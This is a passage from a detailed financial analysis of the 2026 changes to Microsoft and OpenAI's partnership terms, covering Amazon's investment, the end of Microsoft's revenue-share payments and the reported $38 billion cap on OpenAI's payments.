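Reuters compared the condition with catastrophe bonds, whose investors take on the risk of a disaster such as a hurricane in return for regular payments. Vague wording in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds use triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. OpenAI and Microsoft had improved their original clause by adding a referee, but they had not published a trigger that anyone could check. They dropped the condition six months later.

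### Amazon's $50 billion and Microsoft's objection

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company, with $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. The investment was part of a $110 billion funding round, in which SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia were to provide $30 billion each.

Two days before the announcement, the Reuters article *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the $35 billion could depend on a stock market listing or an AGI milestone. Amazon's filings confirm only the listing condition. According to GeekWire, Amazon must buy its remaining shares if OpenAI notifies it of a confidential filing to go public, or if OpenAI reaches a milestone that Amazon blacked out in the published document. The commitment expires at the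 end of 2028.

If the hidden milestone is AGI, a single event could have brought OpenAI $35 billion from Amazon and ended its payments to Microsoft. But the two contracts may define AGI differently, and Amazon's may not involve Microsoft's panel.

Amazon also became a seller of OpenAI's products. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that want to build and manage AI agents. OpenAI and Amazon would also develop a "Stateful Runtime Environment", a service for running agents that remember earlier work, and sell it through AWS. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for AWS computing. (That $38 billion has nothing to do with the reported cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which happens to be the same amount.)

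OpenAI and Microsoft issued their joint statement the same day to explain how the deal fitted with their own agreement. They wrote that the revenue share had "always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. OpenAI therefore could not avoid paying Microsoft its 20% by selling through Amazon. If a customer paid AWS $100 for an OpenAI product and AWS passed on $70, OpenAI would owe Microsoft at least $14, and $20 if the contract counts the full price as revenue.

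Microsoft had more to lose on the computing, because Amazon might win the business of running the models for customers who bought through it. The joint statement addressed this by distinguishing stateless APIs, which retain nothing between requests, from stateful services, which keep the context and memory of earlier work. Azure remained the exclusive host of stateless API calls, including any that resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon.

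This distinction might not hold up in practice. An agent that remembers its work still has to send requests to a model, and if each request counts as a stateless call, much of Amazon's new service would have to run on Azure. The terms for Frontier were even less clear. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote in their joint statement that Frontier would stay on Azure, but OpenAI wrote in the Amazon announcement that its new computing capacity at AWS would help meet demand for Frontier. These statements could both be true if Azure hosted the platform and AWS ran some of the work behind it, but the companies could easily have disagreed about this.

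In the February statement, Microsoft said it was "excited to see" what OpenAI and Amazon would build. The dispute became public within three weeks. On 18 March, Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Microsoft was considering suing both companies over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without breaching its agreement with Microsoft.

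Microsoft did not sue, as Foley noted. A lawsuit could have delayed OpenAI's listing, and with it Amazon's $35 billion, but it would also have reduced the value of Microsoft's own stake. The timing makes the Amazon deal the most likely immediate cause for reopening the six-month-old agreement, though neither company has publicly named it as the reason. Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud less than six weeks after the report of a possible lawsuit.

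## The April 2026 terms and the end of Microsoft's payments

The contract that ended the dispute over Amazon isn't public. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI each posted the same five-point summary of it. Two of the points, totaling 35 words, cover the revenue share. The companies added little that week beyond a brief exchange on Microsoft's earnings call two days later.

### The five points

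Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products will "ship first on Azure". But OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud, which ends Azure's exclusive right to the API. Foley pointed out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly permitting what OpenAI had already arranged.

OpenAI can launch a product on another cloud before Azure only if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what the product needs. Taken literally, both conditions have to hold. If a product needed a kind of chip that Azure lacked, and Microsoft decided to install it, OpenAI would have to wait. Foley paraphrased the condition as "unable or unwilling", which would let OpenAI use another cloud at once. The companies also didn't specify how long Azure's head start lasts. A year would preserve much of Microsoft's old exclusivity, but a day would be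 worth very little to it.

Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. In the joint statement about the Amazon deal two months earlier, Microsoft (2026) still described the licence as exclusive.

Microsoft wrote about its own payments only that it "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI". OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

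That last phrase removes the AGI condition, although the companies avoided the term. Under the old arrangement, OpenAI's payments depended on AGI, and a panel of experts was to assess whether OpenAI had reached it. Quartz misread the change as meaning that Microsoft no longer has to make that assessment before working out its obligations. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods may still end if the panel verifies AGI, because the April summary covers only models and products.

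The fifth point is that Microsoft remains a major shareholder, which changes nothing.

| Term | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reported as about 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models on Azure, plus a share of Bing revenue | None |
| Rate of OpenAI's payments | Reported as 20% | The same |
| When OpenAI's payments end | When a panel verifies AGI | After 2030, or earlier if they reach the cap |
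| Limit on the total OpenAI pays | None published | A cap, with no amount published |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's API on other clouds | Only for US national security customers | Allowed for everyone |
| OpenAI's other products on other clouds | Allowed, though the companies' statements about Frontier were unclear | Allowed |
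| Launch of new products | No published rule | First on Azure, with one exception |

### What the companies left out

The companies did not disclose the percentage, but they confirmed that it hadn't changed, so good evidence about the old rate is also evidence about the new one. Quartz reported that a source with knowledge of the deal told CNBC the rate was still 20%. This matches what reporters had heard about the earlier terms, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, an Ars Technica article, used the same figure.

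They did not give the amount of the cap either. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* called it "unspecified".

The announcement also doesn't define the revenue to which the percentage applies. The leaked figures for the first half of 2025 suggest that OpenAI owed its 20% on only about 70% of its revenue, or 14% of the total. If the amendment had extended the share to all of OpenAI's revenue, its payments would have risen by more than 40% "at the same percentage". There is no sign that this happened, but the announcement doesn't rule it out.

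"Through 2030" is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI owes a share on every sale it makes until the end of that year, or that it makes its last payment by then. The difference matters because the October 2025 agreement let OpenAI spread its payments over a longer period, so part of what it owes on a sale in November 2030 might fall due in 2031 or 2032. The companies did not disclose whether the amendment kept that schedule. Microsoft seems unlikely to have agreed to write off money it had already earned, which favours the first reading.

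The companies also did not say when Microsoft's payments stopped. It could have been the day of the announcement, the day they signed, or the start or end of a quarter. At the 2025 level of $303 million a year, each month's difference is worth about $25 million.

The companies did not specify in the announcement whether OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of sales through other clouds, but it probably does. Their February joint statement had counted such sales, and they listed no exemption in April. It would also be strange for Microsoft to let OpenAI sell through Amazon and give up its share of those sales at the same time.

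### Azure, Bing and Copilot

Accounts of the announcement differ on what Microsoft stopped paying for. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft will no longer pay a share "on OpenAI products it resells on its cloud". That covers the models Microsoft sells through Azure, but it may not cover Bing, which earns its money from advertising.

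The companies' own statement includes no such limit. Neither does OODA Loop's *Microsoft to Stop Sharing Revenue With Main AI Partner OpenAI*, a short news brief that seems to quote an earlier version of Bloomberg's story. If so, Bloomberg's reporters narrowed their wording when they updated the article. They may have learned that the payments only ever covered resold products, or they may have wanted to explain what the payments were mostly for.

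The broader reading is more likely to be right. On the earnings call, Hood spoke of the "elimination of our rev share to them", again without mentioning any exception. If Microsoft still owed OpenAI part of its Bing revenue, she would have had good reason to be more precise with investors. The amount in question may also be small, since Azure sales seem to account for almost all of the $303 million that Microsoft paid in 2025.

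Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* reported that Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI for what it makes from Copilot. This implies that it used to, which is doubtful. A payment of $303 million is 20% of $1.515 billion. Even if the reported $1.5 billion of Azure sales was $1.45 billion before rounding, Microsoft could have owed 20% on only $65 million of other sales. Copilot for office workers had more than 20 million paid seats by the end of March 2026, according to Nadella, and must have brought in far more than $65 million the year before. Microsoft could have paid a much lower rate on Copilot, or settled with OpenAI in some way that the leaked accounts record elsewhere, but there is no good evidence that it owed the standard share.

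Future payments don't depend on which of these accounts of the old payments is correct. If Microsoft owes OpenAI no revenue share at all, it can use OpenAI's models in Copilot, Bing or any other product and keep all the revenue.

### Where $100 goes

The table shows how $100 of customer spending on OpenAI's technology is split, before computing costs. It uses the reported revenue-share rate of 20%. For sales through a rival cloud, it assumes the rival passes $70 on to OpenAI, because the real figure isn't public.

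| Who makes the sale | Before the amendment | After the amendment | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI pays Microsoft $20 and keeps $80 | The same, until the end of 2030 or until payments reach the cap | Whether all of OpenAI's products count |
| Microsoft, on Azure | Microsoft pays OpenAI $20 and keeps $80 | Microsoft keeps $100 | The date of the change |
| A rival cloud, selling the API | Not allowed, except to US national security customers | OpenAI receives $70, pays Microsoft $14 and keeps $56 | How much the rival passes on, whether the sale counts, and whether OpenAI owes 20% of $70 or of $100 |
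| A rival cloud, selling other products | OpenAI receives $70, pays Microsoft $14 and keeps $56 | The same | The same three things |

If OpenAI owes 20% of the full $100 that a rival's customer pays, it pays Microsoft $20 and keeps $50. Once its payments reach the cap, or after 2030, it keeps the whole $70.

Microsoft also loses some hosting business on API sales through other clouds. Before the amendment, if Amazon's customers had used the API through a service that Amazon and OpenAI built together, Microsoft would have earned money for the computing as well as its share of OpenAI's revenue. Amazon can now do that computing itself.

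The largest change per sale is on Azure, and it alters how the two companies compete for the same customer. Suppose running the models costs $50 for every $100 of sales, whichever company makes the sale. Before the amendment, OpenAI made $30 on each $100 of direct sales, after paying Microsoft $20 and spending $50 on computing. It made $20 on each $100 of Azure sales, so losing a $100 sale to Microsoft cost it only $10. OpenAI now makes nothing on Azure sales, so losing the same sale costs it $30.

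The same is true for Microsoft. It used to make $30 on an Azure sale and $20 on a direct sale by OpenAI, so winning the customer was worth $10. It now makes $50 on the Azure sale and still makes $20 on the direct sale, so winning the customer is worth $30. These figures ignore any profit Microsoft makes when OpenAI rents computing from Azure. On these numbers, the amendment tripled what each company gains by taking a sale from the other. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Agrees to End Revenue-Sharing With OpenAI* called Microsoft both a partner and a competitor of OpenAI.

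Customers could benefit if Microsoft used some of the extra $20 to lower its prices, but the companies announced nothing about prices. Dawn Sizer, whose firm resells Microsoft products, told CRN that she expected margins and licensing terms to change again.

### OpenAI pays more at first

In the short run, OpenAI pays more on net under the April 2026 terms because Microsoft no longer pays anything back to it. Readers could take the San Mateo Daily Journal's headline, *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step*, to mean that OpenAI now pays less.

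The estimates for 2024 show how this works.

| 2024, in millions of dollars | Actual terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gross share, at 20% | 740 | 740 |
| Microsoft's payments, estimated | −246 | 0 |
| OpenAI's net payment | 494 | 740 |

OpenAI's net payment would have been 50% higher, with no change in its own sales or in the percentage it pays.

This probably overstates the effect in 2026. The $246 million may be too high, and OpenAI's own sales have since grown much faster than Microsoft's payments. Without the $303 million that Microsoft paid in 2025, OpenAI's net payment for that year would have been 13% to 24% higher, depending on the size of its gross share.

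Microsoft's $303 million was unusually profitable income for OpenAI, because Microsoft ran the models on Azure at its own expense and OpenAI had to develop them in any case. Nearly all of it therefore reduced OpenAI's losses. Without it, OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of $20.9 billion would have been about 1.4% larger. Its reported revenue would also have been about 2% lower if OpenAI counted the payments as revenue, as it seems to have done.

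By 2026 the sum at stake was probably larger. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to developers through a part of Azure called Foundry, alongside models from Anthropic and others. On the July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that Foundry's revenue had more than doubled in a year. If sales of OpenAI's models grew at the same rate, Microsoft would have owed OpenAI more than $600 million for 2026 under the old terms. But OpenAI's part may have grown more slowly than the rest, because customers were spreading their spending over more models. Nadella had told investors in April that the number of Foundry customers using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had doubled in a quarter.

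Microsoft has not disclosed how much it saved. Neither Hood nor Nadella brought up the revenue share on the July call. In its annual filing that month, Microsoft combined the share it receives from OpenAI with OpenAI's other payments.

### What Microsoft told investors

On the April call, Evercore analyst Kirk Materne asked Hood whether investors should change their financial models because of the new agreement, but Hood gave no numbers.

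She said that having the revenue share "exist through 2030" was predictable and that this was "a real positive for us". That fairly describes what Microsoft gained from removing the AGI condition.

The payments are not very predictable, though. They rise and fall with OpenAI's sales, which more than tripled in 2025, and the cap could end them before 2030. Faster growth makes an early end more likely. Hood did not mention the cap, so an investor who heard only her answer could reasonably have assumed that Microsoft would collect 20% of OpenAI's revenue every year to 2030.

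Nadella started with the royalty-free licence and said that "we fully plan to exploit it". Earlier in the call, he had described how Microsoft was adapting OpenAI's technology to make Copilot better and cheaper to run. Hood made a similar point when another analyst asked why AI might become more profitable than investors expected. She said that technology Microsoft gets from its partners is "obviously free to us for a long time" and that this helps its margins.

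The value of "royalty free" to Microsoft depends on the product. For models sold on Azure, it saves Microsoft $20 on every $100 of sales. For Copilot, it may save nothing, if Microsoft never owed OpenAI a share of that revenue. Nadella was probably thinking mainly of new products, which Microsoft can build on OpenAI's models for another six years.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models also outlasts the revenue share by two years. In 2031 and 2032, Microsoft can use the models without paying for each sale, and OpenAI can sell its own products without paying Microsoft. Unless the companies renegotiate again, their main remaining financial links will then be Microsoft's shareholding and OpenAI's Azure bills.

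Microsoft's shares fell only about 1% on the day of the announcement, according to Quartz. They had risen as much as 4.2% when the companies announced the October 2025 agreement.

### Exclusivity in return for Microsoft's payments

Bloomberg described the deal as an exchange in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped sharing revenue from selling them. The companies did not link the two terms in their announcement, but the exchange makes sense because a cloud provider has less reason to pay for the right to sell a product when its competitors can sell it too.

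Microsoft's exclusivity protected it against other clouds, but OpenAI could always sell its models directly. A business that kept its data and software on Amazon's cloud had to deal with OpenAI separately or move some of its work to Azure.

Microsoft can afford to lose quite a lot of its sales before the exchange leaves it worse off, since it now makes $20 more on each $100 that it keeps. How much depends on what it costs to run the models. If the cost is *c* dollars per $100 of sales, Microsoft used to make 80 − *c* and now makes 100 − *c*. It breaks even if it keeps this fraction of its old sales:

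(80 − *c*) ÷ (100 − *c*)

Customers who leave for another cloud still bring Microsoft some money through OpenAI's payments. The last column of the table again assumes that Microsoft receives $14 for every $100 they spend.

| Cost of running the models, per $100 of sales | Sales Microsoft can lose if it gets nothing from them | Sales it can lose if it gets $14 per $100 from them |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 29% | 36% |
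| $50 | 40% | 56% |
| $70 | 67% | All of them |

In the bottom row, Microsoft used to make only $10 on each $100 of Azure sales, so it would earn more by collecting $14 from a sale that cost it nothing.

The last column is somewhat too favourable to Microsoft. If OpenAI is going to reach the cap before the end of 2030 anyway, sales through Amazon get Microsoft its money sooner but don't increase the total. Exclusivity was also worth more than the profit on the models, because it drew businesses to Azure, where they might also buy storage, databases and security software. Bloomberg credited exclusivity with boosting Microsoft's cloud sales early in the AI boom.

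On the other hand, Microsoft was short of computing capacity in 2026. Hood told investors in April that she expected demand to keep exceeding supply at least through the end of the year. If a customer took its OpenAI work to Amazon, Microsoft could probably rent the freed capacity to someone else. Two days after the announcement, Hood forecast that Azure's revenue would grow by 39% to 40% in the current quarter and slightly faster in the second half of the year, so she evidently did not expect the loss of exclusivity to hurt sales soon. The loss could matter more if the shortage ends and cloud providers have to compete harder for customers.

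The exchange that Bloomberg described only partly explains why Microsoft agreed to the deal. The $303 million that Microsoft paid in 2025 was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue of $331 billion. A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI could have cost Microsoft as much as $2.6 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 sales, and much more as those sales grew. Removing that risk was probably worth more to Microsoft than ending its own payments. In return, Microsoft accepted an end date and a cap on OpenAI's payments, which could in principle have continued indefinitely.

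In the exchange, OpenAI gave up a small, reliable income and gained access to a much larger market. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, had written in an internal memo that month that the original partnership terms limited the company's ability to reach business customers, according to a CNBC report that Quartz cited.

The amount OpenAI would have to sell through other clouds to replace the lost income depends on terms that aren't public. If Amazon and Google offered the same terms that Microsoft used to, they would pay OpenAI $20 on each $100 of sales and run the models at their own expense. OpenAI would owe Microsoft $4 of the $20 and keep $16. To replace $303 million a year, it would need about $1.9 billion of annual sales on those clouds, which is more than Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models on Azure in 2025.

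If OpenAI instead owes Microsoft 20% of the full price that customers pay, it would have to hand over the whole $20 and would make nothing. OpenAI would hardly have pushed for access to other clouds on those terms, so either the share applies only to the money OpenAI receives, or other clouds pass on considerably more than Microsoft did.

OpenAI could also end up worse off if a business that buys from it directly switches to buying through Amazon. With computing at $50 per $100 of sales, OpenAI makes $30 on the direct sale, but only $16 through a cloud that offers Microsoft's old terms. OpenAI would gain if a customer moved to Amazon from Azure on those terms, because it would make $16 on sales that earned it $20 before April 2026 but now earn it nothing.

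## The reported $38 billion cap and what it saves OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a total cap on OpenAI's payments in April 2026 but did not disclose its size. On 11 May, Sri Muppidi and Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that the cap was $38 billion. Under its original agreement to share 20% of its revenue, OpenAI could have paid Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 if it met its long-term revenue goals. The difference is the $97 billion saving in the article's headline, *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*.

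The reported $38 billion figure comes from one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Palyekar wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* that Reuters could not immediately verify the figure and that neither company had responded. Other outlets repeated the figure, but this adds little evidence for it. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, for example, credited it to The Information.

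The reported $38 billion cap is probably right or close to it, because The Information's sources have been fairly good on this subject. In September 2025 they were roughly right about the size of Microsoft's stake, though the lower revenue share they said OpenAI expected never came about.

### How the cap works

At 20%, a payment of $135 billion implies $675 billion of revenue. OpenAI's payments reach the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. The cap saves OpenAI nothing until then, but afterwards OpenAI keeps the 20 cents of each dollar of revenue that it would otherwise have paid Microsoft.

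| OpenAI's total revenue | Payments at 20%, no cap | Payments with the cap | Saving | Average rate with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 | 20% |
| $190 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion | $0 | 20% |
| $300 billion | $60 billion | $38 billion | $22 billion | 12.7% |
| $675 billion | $135 billion | $38 billion | $97 billion | 5.6% |

If the source was wrong about the cap, the threshold changes by five times the error. For example, a cap of $40 billion would put the threshold at $200 billion.

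The last column can be compared with the rate OpenAI wanted in 2025, when it hoped to get down to about 8% by the end of the decade. A $38 billion cap averages 8% of revenue if OpenAI's revenue totals $475 billion. The cap is better for OpenAI than an immediate cut to 8% would have been if revenue exceeds that amount, and worse if it falls short. Microsoft also gets its money sooner under the cap, because it collects the full 20% until the payments stop.

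Reaching the cap would make the two companies compete harder for the same customers. If computing costs $50 per $100 of sales, as in the earlier example, OpenAI makes $30 on a $100 direct sale before the cap and $50 after it. Microsoft makes $50 on a $100 Azure sale both before and after the cap, but after it Microsoft no longer gets $20 when OpenAI makes the sale instead. Each company would then gain $50 by taking a $100 sale from the other, up from $30.

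### What OpenAI gave up

The $97 billion figure is $135 billion minus $38 billion, so it leaves out the income that OpenAI lost in the same agreement. Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* mentions both changes, but a calculation of OpenAI's net saving has to include both.

Let R be OpenAI's revenue from April 2026 to the end of 2030, in billions of dollars. Let M be Microsoft's sales over the same period that would have earned OpenAI a share under the old terms. Once R is above 190, the cap saves OpenAI 0.2 × (R − 190). The end of Microsoft's payments costs it 0.2 × M. The two changes together benefit OpenAI only if:

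0.2 × (R − 190) > 0.2 × M, and therefore R > 190 + M

If R stays below 190, OpenAI simply loses whatever Microsoft would have paid.

M is hard to estimate. Microsoft reportedly sold $1.5 billion of OpenAI's models through Azure in 2025. If it sold twice as much, $3 billion a year, from April 2026, M would be about 14, and OpenAI would break even at $204 billion of revenue. If Microsoft's sales were $3 billion in 2026 and then doubled every year, M would be 92 and the break-even point would rise to $282 billion. This second scenario is close to a worst case for OpenAI, since it assumes Microsoft would sell $48 billion of OpenAI's models in 2030.

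The formula depends on three assumptions:

- Both companies paid 20%. If Microsoft's rate was really 10%, OpenAI lost half as much and needs R to exceed only 190 + M/2.
- The cap counts payments on sales from April 2026 onwards. If earlier payments count too, OpenAI reaches it sooner.
- The old terms would have run through 2030. They had no published end date after October 2025, and AGI could have ended them at any time.

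The formula also holds sales fixed, even though OpenAI can now sell through Amazon and Google, which should raise R. Some of the customers who buy through those companies would otherwise have bought from Azure. The formula is a fair way to estimate the effect of the two payment changes, but it doesn't measure the value of the whole agreement.

### OpenAI's revenue up to December 2026

OpenAI's revenue grew unevenly in 2026. The Information reported first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion, according to a summary by AskFuzz. Revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It then rose by almost half to $10 billion in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the faster growth to demand for newer models and business products, and Bloomberg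 also mentioned aggressive price cuts.

By the start of December, OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026 and about $105 billion for 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, attributes these figures to The Information and cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had given investors the same forecast.

| Period | OpenAI's revenue | 20% of it | Basis |
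|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.7 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $2.6 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
| January–March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $1.1 billion | Press report |
| April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $1.3 billion | Press report |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $2.0 billion | Press reports |
| October–December 2026 | $12.6 billion | $2.5 billion | What the forecast for 2026 leaves |
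| **All of 2026** | **$35 billion** | **$7 billion** | Company forecast |
| **All of 2027** | **$105 billion** | **$21 billion** | Company forecast |

The forecast for 2026 looks rather cautious. It leaves $12.6 billion for the last quarter, which allows for almost no further growth, since OpenAI told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue, or $12.5 billion a quarter. In October, OpenAI expected annualised revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of December, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina (2026) covered in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. If sales climbed steadily from one rate to the other, the quarter would bring in about $15 billion and the year more than $37 billion. Growth may have slowed in the autumn, or the annualised figures may overstate revenue because they are based on unusually good weeks.

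Tripling revenue to $105 billion in 2027 is more plausible than it sounds, because that is only a little more than double the annual rate OpenAI reported for September. OpenAI has also grown this fast before. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) put its revenue at nearly $2 billion a month at the end of 2025, and nine months later that rate had more than doubled.

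OpenAI's longer-range targets have a mixed record. In April 2025 it projected $129 billion of revenue for 2029. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called this fantasy because revenue would have to more than double every year for five years. Revenue has so far grown faster than that, rising about 250% in 2025, and the $35 billion forecast implies a rise of nearly 170% in 2026. OpenAI would now need to grow about 54% a year to reach the 2029 target.

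OpenAI's spending forecasts have been much less accurate. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. This doesn't affect the cap directly, since a revenue share doesn't depend on costs, but if OpenAI runs short of cash, it may have to spend less on the computing and marketing that its sales depend on.

OpenAI's third-quarter results suggest how much it would save once the payments end. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. A full 20% share of that revenue would be $2 billion. If OpenAI had already reached the cap, it would still have lost $8.9 billion, assuming that it counts the share as an operating cost.

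### When OpenAI would reach the cap

If the count toward the cap starts on 27 April 2026, it excludes about the first $7.6 billion of the year's sales, leaving about $27 billion for the rest of 2026. Adding the $105 billion forecast for 2027 gives $132 billion, on which OpenAI would owe Microsoft about $26 billion. OpenAI would reach the cap after another $58 billion of sales, probably around the middle of 2028.

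The table shows how the date changes with OpenAI's sales from 2027 on. It assumes that OpenAI has $35 billion in sales in 2026, that sales are spread evenly within each year, and that OpenAI owes 20% of all sales. The first row uses growth of about 30% a year after 2027, the rate OpenAI would need to reach $675 billion in total sales.

| Yearly revenue from 2027 | Cap reached, counting from April 2026 | Cap reached, counting from January 2024 | Saving through 2030, counting from April 2026 |
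|---|---|---|---|
| $105 billion, then 30% growth a year | June 2028 | March 2028 | $97 billion |
| $105 billion, no growth | July 2028 | April 2028 | $51 billion |
| $70 billion, no growth | April 2029 | December 2028 | $23 billion |
| $50 billion, no growth | April 2030 | October 2029 | $7 billion |
| $40 billion, no growth | Not reached | June 2030 | $0 |

OpenAI needs to average about $41 billion a year in revenue from 2027 to 2030 to reach the cap in time. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year, so it will very likely reach the cap unless its sales almost stop growing. It is very likely to save something as a result, but how much is much less certain.

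If anything, the dates in the first two rows are a little late. If OpenAI made $105 billion in 2027 and grew at a steady rate each quarter, it would be selling about $38 billion a quarter by the end of that year. If sales then stayed at that level, it would reach the cap in May 2028.

These dates are also much earlier than OpenAI's older projections suggested. Sacra had reported that OpenAI expected to share more than $13 billion of revenue in 2026 and 2027 combined, mostly with Microsoft. Under the December forecast, 20% of sales in those two years would be $28 billion. Part of the gap may come from payments that OpenAI could postpone under the October 2025 terms, but most of it probably reflects higher expected sales.

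It is unclear whether earlier payments count toward the cap, because a "total cap" could cover everything OpenAI has ever paid under the arrangement. OpenAI's revenue from January 2024 to late April 2026 was about $24 billion, and 20% of that is $4.9 billion. The actual payments were probably lower, since some revenue seems to have been exempt. Payments before 2024 would add to the total, but OpenAI was much smaller then.

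If the whole $4.9 billion counts toward the $38 billion cap, OpenAI has only $33.1 billion left to pay. On its own forecast, OpenAI would then reach the cap two or three months sooner, because by 2028 it would be paying $4.9 billion every two or three months. If sales stayed at $50 billion a year, it would reach the cap about six months sooner.

The Information's comparison is weak evidence that the cap counts only payments from 2026 onward. Subtracting $38 billion from $135 billion makes sense only if both sums cover the same period, and an article about what OpenAI would save through 2030 most likely covers future payments. But the $135 billion could also include past payments.

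A larger uncertainty is how much of OpenAI's revenue is subject to sharing. The leaked figures for the first half of 2025 suggested that OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of only about 70% of its revenue. If that were still true, OpenAI would need $271 billion of total revenue to reach the cap. With sales of $105 billion a year from 2027, it would reach the cap in April 2029 instead of July 2028.

Sales through other clouds could instead bring OpenAI to the cap sooner. TechCrunch noted, and Dina relayed, that OpenAI counts only its own portion of some partner sales as revenue. If the contract applies the 20% to the full price that the partner's customers pay, OpenAI owes Microsoft more than a fifth of its reported revenue.

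If the April amendment kept the deferred payments agreed in October 2025, OpenAI could incur the last of the $38 billion in 2028 and still be paying it off later.

### How much of the $97 billion is likely

The Information's article described $135 billion as the most OpenAI might have paid if it met its long-term goals. The headline omitted that condition and presented the difference between $135 billion and the $38 billion cap as a saving. Business Chief more carefully wrote that the deal "could" save OpenAI that much.

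Nearly half of the $97 billion depends on growth after 2027, the last year in OpenAI's December forecast. If OpenAI's revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027 and then stops growing, it saves $51 billion. The other $46 billion requires revenue to grow about 30% a year from 2028 to 2030, reaching roughly $230 billion in 2030. That growth would be slow by OpenAI's standards, but few companies near that size have sustained it. If revenue only doubles in 2027 and then levels off, the saving falls to $23 billion.

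"Saving" is an odd word for this, because the amount is large only if OpenAI meets its goals. If OpenAI sold $675 billion of products, it would find it easier to pay $135 billion than it does to pay $7 billion in 2026. The cap saves OpenAI nothing in the years when it is shortest of cash relative to its sales.

OpenAI would also have to wait for the savings, which on the path to $675 billion would be about $16 billion in 2028, $35 billion in 2029 and $46 billion in 2030. A dollar in 2030 is worth less than a dollar now, because a company can invest today's dollar or use it to borrow less. Discounted at 10% a year, the savings would be worth about $69 billion in April 2026, and at 15% they would be worth about $60 billion. The higher rate may suit OpenAI better, since it has no credit rating from the major agencies and the Financial Times reported that this makes borrowing expensive.

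OpenAI lost Microsoft's payments immediately, but the loss is small compared with what the cap would save it. If Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models would have doubled every year, OpenAI would have given up about $2.6 billion by June 2028. Once it reached the cap, it would save more than $2 billion a month and make up the loss within about six weeks, though it would have less money during the two years before that.

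The AGI condition could change the result far more. The $135 billion figure is based on OpenAI paying until the end of 2030, but under the terms that the April amendment replaced, its payments would have ended when a panel verified AGI. In the table, OpenAI stays on the path to $675 billion and only the verification date varies.

| AGI verified under the old terms | OpenAI would have paid | OpenAI pays with the cap | Saving |
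|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | $26 billion | $38 billion | −$12 billion |
| End of 2028 | $54 billion | $38 billion | $16 billion |
| End of 2029 | $89 billion | $38 billion | $51 billion |
| Not before 2031 | $135 billion | $38 billion | $97 billion |

If the panel would have verified AGI before June 2028, OpenAI pays more under the new terms than under the old ones. It gave up the chance to stop paying early in return for a cap on its total payments.

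The value of that chance depended on whether the unpublished definition of AGI required OpenAI to earn huge profits or only to have systems capable of earning them. Actual profits that large now look very unlikely by 2030. OpenAI projected in a July 2026 presentation that it would consume $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report that Dina cited. If capable systems were enough, the payments might have ended within a couple of years, and the $97 billion would be much too high.

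The $135 billion figure could also be too low, because it covers payments only through 2030. The October 2025 terms had no published end date, but Sacra put it at 2032. If OpenAI would have kept paying through 2032, the new terms save it another $42 billion, even with sales of only $105 billion a year. That saving would come from the cap if OpenAI had already paid $38 billion by the end of 2030, and otherwise from the new end date.

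## What company filings have shown since June 2026

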